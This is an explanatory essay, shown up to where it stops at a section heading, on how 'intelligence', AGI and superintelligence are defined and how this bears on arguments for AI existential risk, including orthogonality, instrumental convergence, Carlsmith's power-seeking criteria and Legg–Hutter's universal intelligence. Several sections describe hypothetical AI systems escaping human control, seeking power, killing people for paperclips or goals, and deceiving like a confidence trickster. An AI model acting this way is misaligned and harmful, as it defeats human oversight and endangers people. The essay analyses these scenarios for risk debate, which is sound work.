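# What counts as intelligence in debates on AI risk, and whether today's systems meet the weaker definitions

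## The dispute and its basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do about as wide a range of mental work as a person can, about as well. In 2026 people disagreed in public about whether such a system already exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, argued that it does. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke of an "AGI era" when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September. Other researchers deny that AGI exists, among them Joscha Bach, who worked on it long before companies took up the term.

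The two camps use different tests for intelligence. Chen and colleagues, as Johnson reported for their university, looked for strong performance across many fields, from mathematics to creative work. Bach, in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), objects to how the machines acquired their abilities, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about what "intelligence" means. This matters for arguments about AI risk because a warning about "superintelligence", or a law about "general-purpose" systems, covers more or fewer machines depending on how those terms are defined.

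### The three parts of a threshold

Any threshold for machine intelligence has three parts: the property the speaker claims for the machine, the test that stands for that property, and the score the speaker accepts as a pass. Public claims often leave out all three. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

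If the property is skill at arithmetic, the test is a timed page of long multiplications, and the cut-off is the score of an average adult, then a pocket calculator passes. A chatbot also passes, at least if it may run a small program to do the calculations. An eighteen-year-old who has just left school is roughly an average adult and could score above or below the cut-off.

If we use the same page of sums and the same cut-off to test for general intelligence instead of skill at arithmetic, everyone's marks stay the same, but the calculator now counts as a general intelligence, which nobody believes it is. The table continues the exercise, and its verdicts are the obvious ones, not measurements.

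| Property claimed | Test | Cut-off | Calculator | School-leaver | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at arithmetic | Page of multiplications | Average adult | Passes | Borderline | Passes |
| General intelligence | Page of multiplications | Average adult | Passes | Borderline | Passes |
| General intelligence | Mixed written paper: sums, a letter, a timetable, a short story to explain | Average adult | Fails | Borderline | Passes |
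| General intelligence | The same written paper | A specialist in each subject | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| General intelligence | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Average adult | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence* attributes to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak the coffee test, in which a machine must enter an average American home and work out how to make coffee. A chatbot fails this test because it has no hands. That failure counts against its intelligence if intelligence means being able to do what people do. Someone who takes it to mean being able to think through what people think through will want a different test, perhaps one where the chatbot directs a person in the kitchen.

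### What "intelligence" has meant

There is no standard definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers. Among the psychologists, Lewis Terman defines intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, Walter Dearborn as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity". The AI researchers tend to define it in terms of goals and problems. Marvin Minsky defines it as the ability to solve hard problems, while Roger Schank says it "means getting better over time".

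Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is shallower than it looks. In the definitions they collected, intelligence is usually a property of an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when the goal or the surroundings change. They combine these features to define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave out learning and understanding because, they argue, an agent would need both to succeed so widely.

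Legg and Hutter's definition can disagree with Schank's. Imagine a system that learned an enormous amount in training and then stopped learning. It could succeed in a wide range of environments and so rate highly under Legg and Hutter's definition, but under Schank's it would stop being intelligent when it stopped improving. Existing language models are close to this, because companies normally stop changing a model's internal numbers before they release it, though the model can still pick things up within a single conversation. Legg and Hutter's definition is still a reasonable default, because it is broad and does not require a machine to resemble a person.

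It does not tell anyone how to find out whether a given machine qualifies. That requires an operational definition, which states the observations or tests that settle the matter. The bluntest in the collection comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This settles what the word means, but if the test defines intelligence, nobody can ask whether it is a good test, and changing the test changes the meaning of the word. Hans Eysenck, another psychologist in the collection, separated test performance from other senses of intelligence. He used "intelligence A" for the biology of the brain, "intelligence B" for what shows in everyday behaviour, and "intelligence C" for performance on the tests.

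Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property that its users say it measures. A page of multiplications has high construct validity for arithmetic and very little for general intelligence. Among people, a narrow test can still be a rough sign of broad ability, because someone who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be fairly good at others. Arthur Jensen's entry in the collection describes intelligence as a general factor running through all types of performance. A calculator, however, multiplies well without having any other mental ability, so its score on the test isn't a sign of anything broader. An exam designed for people may likewise have been informative only because people were taking it, which is a reason for caution whenever a machine does well on one.

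Intelligence tests built for machines have problems too. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles widely used as an intelligence test for AI, with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better in the votes. Models also ranked differently across practical tasks, which were answering questions, picking out names from text and coding. The LMArena result seems less damaging than the differences across practical tasks, since voters may reward tone and layout as well as ability, and a sound intelligence test need not predict either. But anyone who treats a puzzle score as a measure of a general underlying quality needs to explain why it predicts so little else.

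### General intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring range directly instead of looking for the inner quality. General intelligence here means competence across many different kinds of task, including ones that the system's makers did not build it for. It is separate from *how good* the system is at any of them. Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that AGI arrived with those early models because they were general.

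As a first approximation, Dhar and colleagues write generality as an average. Let f(t) be a system's success on task t, from 0 to 1, and let q(t) be the share of all tasks that t makes up. Then

generality = sum over all tasks of q(t) × f(t).

The calculator scores 1 on sums and 0 on everything else. If sums make up 2% of the tasks, its generality is 0.02. If the list of tasks comes from a bookkeeper's desk and sums make up 60%, its generality is 0.6, which might be higher than some people's. The formula is clear enough, but somebody has to choose q, and that choice is contentious. An average also hides the pattern of failure, as Dhar and colleagues stress. One system may miss only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails at some trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues would therefore chart success against difficulty instead of relying on the average alone.

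AGI adds a level to the range, since it means general intelligence at about human level, but definitions differ beyond that. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares three companies' versions. Microsoft describes the common view of AGI as matching human performance at *all* tasks. Google DeepMind requires a system to be at least as capable as people at *most cognitive* tasks, and OpenAI's charter requires autonomous systems that *outperform* people at most *economically valuable* work. A system could meet Google DeepMind's definition without coming near the one Microsoft describes. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that "human" is also loose, because the comparison might be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average. These standards are very far apart in any specialised subject. The average adult cannot read a brain scan at all, so a machine that cannot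 read one either would match the average human level in radiology.

Readers can more easily dispute where a writer sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the writer defines the term before judging a system. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick defined AGI as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. He concluded that the model "almost" met his definition, because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

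Superintelligence is a stronger claim than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. The mix-up matters because evidence that a system falls short of superintelligence is not evidence that it falls short of AGI.

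The word had a public trial in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Independent mathematicians then ran the proof, 17 million lines of code, through several checking programs and reported that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Elon Musk responded that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in the wording that Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* gives, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) observes that he did not identify the model he had in mind. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds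 pick up in 20 hours of practice. (A reader objected that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) records.)

Bostrom's definition requires superiority in nearly all domains, and neither man's evidence is enough to show whether AI meets it. A proof, however hard, shows ability in one domain, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind it does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. A system could also fail at driving and still be superior in nearly every other domain. Settling the question would take results from a broad sample of domains, which neither man offered.

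### Three things "weak" can mean

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished strong AI, the thesis that a computer running the right program really has a mind, from weak AI, the thesis that a computer at most simulates a mind and is useful for studying minds. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. People outside get sensible replies, but the man doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Whether or not the argument works, his distinction does not depend on skill, so a machine that outperformed every human at everything could still be weak AI in his sense.

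Many writers use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, a system that works in only one area, however well it performs there. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of a chess champion program that lacks the general intelligence even to play checkers.

In "weak *threshold*", by contrast, "weak" describes the cut-off rather than the system. A weak threshold for "intelligent" or "general" is set at or below what an ordinary adult can do, while a strong one is set at expert level or above, or across nearly all human work. The forecasting site Metaculus uses "weakly" in this sense when it applies the term "weakly general AI" to a single system that passes four listed tests.

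One of these three terms can easily apply to a system when another does not. A chatbot that converses as well as an ordinary adult on most subjects meets a weak threshold for generality and is therefore not narrow AI, but its performance does not show whether Searle would have been right to deny it a mind. Someone who dismisses a system as "only weak AI" may doubt its inner life or its range. It is worth asking which, because a longer list of things the system can do answers only the doubt about range.

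### Model, agent and harness

The thing under test also needs a name, and "the AI" is too vague. In a chatbot the model is the trained network itself, a very large set of numbers that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during a test; Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists prompt assembly, access to tools, memory and recovery from errors among its jobs. Run the two in a loop towards some goal, so that the model proposes an action, the harness performs it and the result goes back to the model as new input, and the combination is an agent. (Legg and Hutter use "agent" more widely, for anything that pursues goals in an environment, people and animals included.)

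A test score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that connects it to the test. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments from the nonprofit ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Using the second harness is not obviously cheating, since a person working through a puzzle also keeps her train of thought. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers cannot use it, so the lower score is fairer for comparing companies' models.

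One model can also get credit for another's work. Within days of the AGI claims for Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them, and that the claim about general intelligence was about Astra. Headlines tended to miss this distinction.

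## What arguments for AI risk need intelligence to mean

The best-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity uses the word "intelligence" twice, and philosophers disagree about whether it has the same meaning both times. If it doesn't, the conclusion does not follow, however plausible each step looks alone. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion, which in slightly fuller wording are:

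1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would escape human control.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So a superintelligent AI might pursue a goal that is fatal to people.

The usual argument for premise 1 is that designing AI is itself intellectual work, so a machine about as able as its designers could build a better one. That machine could build a better one still, and people would struggle to control the result. The argument for AI risk also needs premise 2, because if great intelligence always brought good values, a machine beyond human control might not be dangerous.

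An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Odd final goals don't sound lethal in themselves, so the argument also relies on the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) that an agent will usually do better at its final goal, whatever that is, if it survives, keeps the goal and gathers resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. In the standard example, a machine whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips might harm people without any hostility towards them, because their bodies and farmland contain material it could use.

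### Bostrom's definitions and the orthogonality thesis

In a 2012 paper, Nick Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, whatever the goal is. The definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book covers "virtually all domains of interest" but does not specify how such an intellect works inside or whether it has experiences.

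The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) quotes another Bostrom definition in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. It requires an intellect to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". Including wisdom makes the definition awkward to use in arguments that such an intellect might devote itself to making paperclips.

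The 2012 definition makes the orthogonality thesis easy to believe. Decision theorists describe an ideal planner as one that picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of a = sum over all outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o).

P is the planner's forecast of what each action will lead to, and U is how much the planner values each outcome. Suppose a program that dispatches ambulances predicts that an ambulance will reach the hospital in time with probability 0.9 by road A and 0.4 by road B. If U is 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late, A wins by 0.9 to 0.4. If the two values are swapped, B wins by 0.6 to 0.1. The forecasts and the arithmetic are equally good in both cases, and the formula does not specify which U to use.

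Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, make a similar point about pay in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A capable person who badly needed money could work out how to make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes for pay. Another mind could run the same calculations and make the cubes without any pay, because the calculations drive its actions directly. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, makes the stronger claim that such an agent need not be especially complicated or twisted.

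Bostrom allows that the orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wants to be less intelligent may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easily engineers could build a given combination or how likely they are to do it by accident.

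### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on its most favourable reading, but they object that these readings use different meanings of "intelligence". Premise 1 seems to be about general intelligence, because it involves imagining something like a person with much more ability. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, because it concerns an agent that finds ways to reach a goal without questioning it. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid, just as "banks lend money, and every river has banks" does not show that rivers lend money.

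They add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence does not help, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part, while the machine that escapes control would also have the rest. So they try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, including for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same. A defender of the thesis who disagrees would have to claim that the machine could not reflect on its goals, could but would not, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but act as before. Müller and Cannon reply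 that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so each of these claims needs an argument.

Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1 if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, the Go program, is already superhuman at reaching the goal its makers gave it, and nobody fears it. It considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognise that the board is in a room with a power supply and that someone could switch the program off. Müller and Cannon call this a change of frame. They illustrate it with the difference between a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

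Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can think beyond its given task would stop short of ethical questions. They imagine an enormously improved "AlphaGo+++". Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't seem to expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both general enough to make the machine a threat to humanity and narrow enough to keep it from ethical reflection.

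Müller and Cannon consider two ways to defend the argument. A defender could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for reflection to find. Müller and Cannon answer that those who warn about AI would then have to admit that extinction is bad only by their own standards, and that nobody has stated or defended this assumption. A defender could instead say that a machine might see what is right but lack any motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon allow that this is possible but think it raises hard questions, such as whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous at all. They also note that anyone who adopts this second defence no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. This concedes a lot, since a defender would presumably be happy to replace a contested premise with a more modest one that leads to the same conclusion.

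### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than we do, because ethics is obviously a domain of interest. He also accepts that it could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but he denies that reflection would usually change the goal.

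His reason is that comparing two goals requires a standard, and the machine's only standard is its current goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will nearly always keep the goal it has. He gives one exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser accepts at once and rewrites its goal, but all the reasoning that led to the change still served its original goal.

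Häggström responds to the objection about a supposedly arbitrary line between thoughts by separating two meanings of Müller and Cannon's word "accessible". A thought may be accessible because a machine can consider it, or because the machine can conclude that it is true. The Go machine can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but it won't necessarily conclude that it does. If "utility" means games won, and killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, the claim is false. A more intelligent machine is also less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, and nobody would call that a gap in its intelligence.

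One could object that "utility" should mean something objective. Häggström replies that the machine would then agree that killing everyone increases suffering, but still not care. Ruling this out would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but can't refute it, and he admits that his defence is slightly circular, because a machine can have a stable paperclip goal only if the Tall Order is false.

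### Whether the argument changes the subject

Bostrom's text mostly supports Häggström. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom explicitly applies the orthogonality thesis to superintelligent agents, so he did not think he was describing a lesser kind of mind. He also considers whether objective moral facts might motivate anyone who fully understood them. He writes that an agent could lack whatever faculty this requires and still have impeccable instrumental rationality. He prefers to call the richer quality that includes this faculty "rationality" or "reason", and he deliberately leaves it out of "intelligence".

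Bostrom's agents can question their goals, too. He lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal, for instance to make its promises credible to others, or because it had always wanted to become a compassionate agent.

The argument can therefore use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. A superintelligence is a system with instrumental intelligence far above ours in nearly every domain, and premise 2 is about the same skill at any level. AlphaGo is not a superintelligence because it has this skill in only one domain. Legg and Hutter's phrase "a wide range of environments" already includes the breadth that Müller and Cannon think is missing. That breadth requires the machine to understand ethics, but not to be motivated by it.

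(Bostrom and Häggström do differ on a detail here. Bostrom leaves room for a superintelligence that fails to grasp some moral facts, which the word "virtually" in his definition permits. Häggström's version grasps all of them and shrugs. The second seems safer ground, because a machine with a large blind spot about ethics would be worse at predicting people.)

This removes the charge of equivocation, but I would not say it leaves the argument strong.

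Häggström's reply assumes a machine with one definite final goal that it knows and applies. People are not like that, and he suggests that we change goals because we are confused about what we want. A superintelligence might be confused in the same way, especially if it learned most of what it knows from people. His reply shows that a clear-headed paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. That is enough to support the "might" in the conclusion, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build such a machine.

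The orthogonality thesis can't establish that likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two claims that are easily confused. The first is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation, and the second is that it is about equally likely to come with any of them. Bostrom argues for something like the first. A reader who expects a random goal has accepted the second without an argument. Häggström concludes that the risk is above zero as long as the Tall Order is not certain. That is correct, but the risk could still be as low as one in a trillion. His own estimate of around 10% over the next hundred years rests on reasons he gives elsewhere.

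### Mitchell against Russell

Mitchell raised a related objection in February 2021, when she debated Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the motion that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). She held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant by an incomplete instruction. In her view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple errand would lack the common sense that ordinary people have, and we would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman.

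Russell argued that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as helpful ones, and that nobody knows how to write down everything we care about as a single objective. According to the Computing Community Consortium's summary, his example was King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and so turned his food and family to gold too. A system whose fixed objective is to maximise clicks on a web page likewise ignores the rest of the world.

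Part of this disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" should mean. Russell counts an entity as intelligent if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. Mitchell wants the word to cover common sense and social judgment too. If we adopted her definition, we would need another name for the machine that burns up the universe, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

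But Mitchell also makes an empirical claim. In her 2019 article she argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't be separated from problem-solving. She concludes that a general AI would acquire its values along with its abilities, from living in human society, and that those values would temper the pursuit of its objectives. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she adds that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert a goal. She admits she can't prove her view. Her evidence comes from humans, and Bostrom would reply that all human minds form one small cluster among possible minds.

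Her point seriously weakens the version of the risk argument in which a superintelligent system misunderstands its instructions. Russell once asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate controller, told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, believed that the solution was to reduce the human population to zero. If the controller misunderstood its instructions, it was not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, because working out what people mean is a domain in which humans do quite well. For the example to work, the controller must have understood the instructions and done something else anyway.

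That version survives Mitchell's objection. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a cube-making machine that "could ace a written exam on ethics" but whose actions still depend only on the number of cubes. Similarly, a confidence trickster understands very well what his victim wants, which makes him better at deceiving them. Mitchell would need to show that a machine can't be like the trickster. Her argument from upbringing doesn't seem to show this, since tricksters had a human upbringing too.

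Mitchell, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody can simply insert a goal into an advanced AI. Mitchell infers that its values will develop alongside its common sense, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer that its values will be complicated, strange and unintended. These are competing predictions about what training does, and neither follows from anyone's definition of intelligence.

### Making the argument without the word

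One way to avoid a dispute about the word "intelligence" is to replace it. An early attempt, Facing the Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, uses "efficient cross-domain optimization" instead. If Bill Gates gave you ten billion dollars, you could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but you would be no more intelligent, so the definition divides an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. This seems right for defining intelligence but wrong for assessing risk, because a mediocre planner with ten billion dollars can do more harm than a brilliant one with ten dollars. An argument about danger should therefore consider an agent's total power, including what its resources add.

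The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, names three properties instead:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
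- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is reasonably accurate about what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

AlphaGo plans, but winning at Go gives it no power over anyone, and its model of the world covers only the board. This answers Müller and Cannon's question about why it isn't a threat without asking whether it is "really" intelligent. Carlsmith also requires less than Bostrom does. Being capable at *some set* of tasks is enough, so a system could have all three properties and still be very bad at comforting a child. He treats the difficulty of giving such systems the right objectives as a separate premise, which he defends with evidence about how people build AI. The orthogonality thesis implies only that this premise could be true.

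Yudkowsky and Soares keep the word "intelligence" but use it for two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that prediction can be scored objectively but steering can't.

Take a forecaster in a place where the sky is blue on eight mornings out of ten. Suppose we pay her whatever probability she gave to the thing that happened. If she honestly says 80% blue and 20% not blue, she earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement has 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If she claims to be certain of blue, she earns 0.8, so the scheme rewards overconfidence. Now pay her the logarithm of the probability. When she says q for blue, her average is

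0.8 × ln(q) + 0.2 × ln(1 − q).

This is highest when q is 0.8, where it is about −0.50. At q = 0.99 it falls to −0.93, and if she claims to be certain, she gets an infinite penalty the first time the sky is grey. Another advantage of logarithms is that her total is the same whether we ask about colour and rain in one question or in two. Companies train language models with this kind of score. Because every forecaster faces the same reality, good forecasters who start from the same information end up with similar forecasts.

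Two agents can be equally good at steering and still steer toward different outcomes, as two generals on opposite sides of a war may do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory, shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, the P and U of the ambulance example. Observations can correct P, but the theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes U ranks highly. More training can therefore make a system's forecasts more accurate without bringing its aims any closer to ours.

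This clearly restates the orthogonality thesis, and it has the same limit. The theorem allows any U, but it doesn't show which ones training tends to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no finite mind is perfectly consistent and that real systems don't have separate modules for predicting and steering. If learning to predict people's words also tends to give a system some of their aims, Mitchell could be largely right in practice even though the theorem is true.

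Prediction and steering also occur in systems that nobody considers a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the stock market predicts company prices better than nearly any individual, and that the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard better than any human. Their warning is about machines that do both far better than people across science, technology, strategy and persuasion. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they compare demanding an exact definition to asking about chemistry in a forest fire, which burns you whether or not you understand it. They are right that a danger doesn't depend on our defining it, but anyone writing rules for AI still has to decide which systems the rules cover.

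### The properties each argument needs

The versions of the argument differ in how broad a system's abilities must be, how far it must outperform people, whether it must plan, and what must be true of its goals. The last row describes the danger that Müller and Cannon still accept after rejecting the standard argument, which is that someone designs or uses a highly capable instrumental system badly.

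| Argument | Range of ability | Level | Planning | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as Häggström defends him | Nearly all domains | Far above human | Required | A stable final goal that ethical reflection doesn't change |
| Russell | Wide enough to act in the world at large | Above human | Required | An objective that people specified badly |
| Carlsmith | Some tasks that bring power | Above the best humans at those tasks | Required, with an accurate idea of what power is good for | Objectives that lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended |
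| Yudkowsky and Soares | Science, technology, strategy and persuasion at least | Far above human | Required, as steering | A destination that people would not choose |
| Müller and Cannon | One field may be enough | High | Not always | Whatever a careless designer or hostile user supplies |

None of these arguments requires consciousness or a humanlike way of thinking, so Searle's doubts about whether a program can have a mind don't affect them. A system that had all the knowledge in textbooks but never planned anything would fit only the last row. One that planned well and was better than any human at hacking and persuasion could fit Carlsmith's row, even if it failed half the proposed tests of general intelligence.

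## Definitions that almost any system meets

The arguments for AI risk depend on machines being very good at a wide range of tasks, but several serious definitions of intelligence don't require this. If we treat those definitions as thresholds, today's chatbots meet them, but so does a thermostat, and so probably does a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Some of these definitions treat intelligence as success at reaching goals, and others as a way of processing information.

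### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) also put their phrase about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments" into mathematical form. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one is the best policy and is right half the time. A better agent would also keep track of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be heavily biased. Nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, because the rewards define it.

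The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, which is simply a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
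- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.

Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, because they did not want a definition with an adjustable setting for how much later rewards count. Without this cap, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every time. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second overtakes it after cycle 640. Which is more intelligent then depends on how much we care about later rewards. With the cap, each environment has its own built-in balance between early and late rewards.

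The factor 2^(−K) sets the weight of each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that shares this preference will do well on average if simple environments have more weight.

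Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that can produce something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long irregular string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves that environment's weight. In Dhar and colleagues' formula for generality, someone had to choose how much each task counts, whereas Legg and Hutter hoped to set the weights mathematically.

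### A worked example

A simplified example has only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. (Real environments would take many more bits.) A specialist earns full reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two. A generalist earns some reward in all three, and the most in the most complex one.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
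|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing one button | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Find the way through a small maze | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.25** | **0.228** |

The generalist's score is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.031 × 0.9, which is about 0.228. The specialist scores higher, even though it can do only one thing, because that thing is the simplest.

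This is a general feature of the measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest. That may be an overstatement, since there are so many complex environments that their tiny weights could add up to a meaningful share of the score. But an environment with a complexity of 100 has a weight of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so failing completely in any one environment that complex would barely change an agent's score.

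If we reverse the complexities, so that pressing the button takes 5 bits to describe and the maze takes 2, the specialist's score falls to 0.031 and the generalist's rises to 0.316, even though neither agent has changed.

### The choice of reference machine

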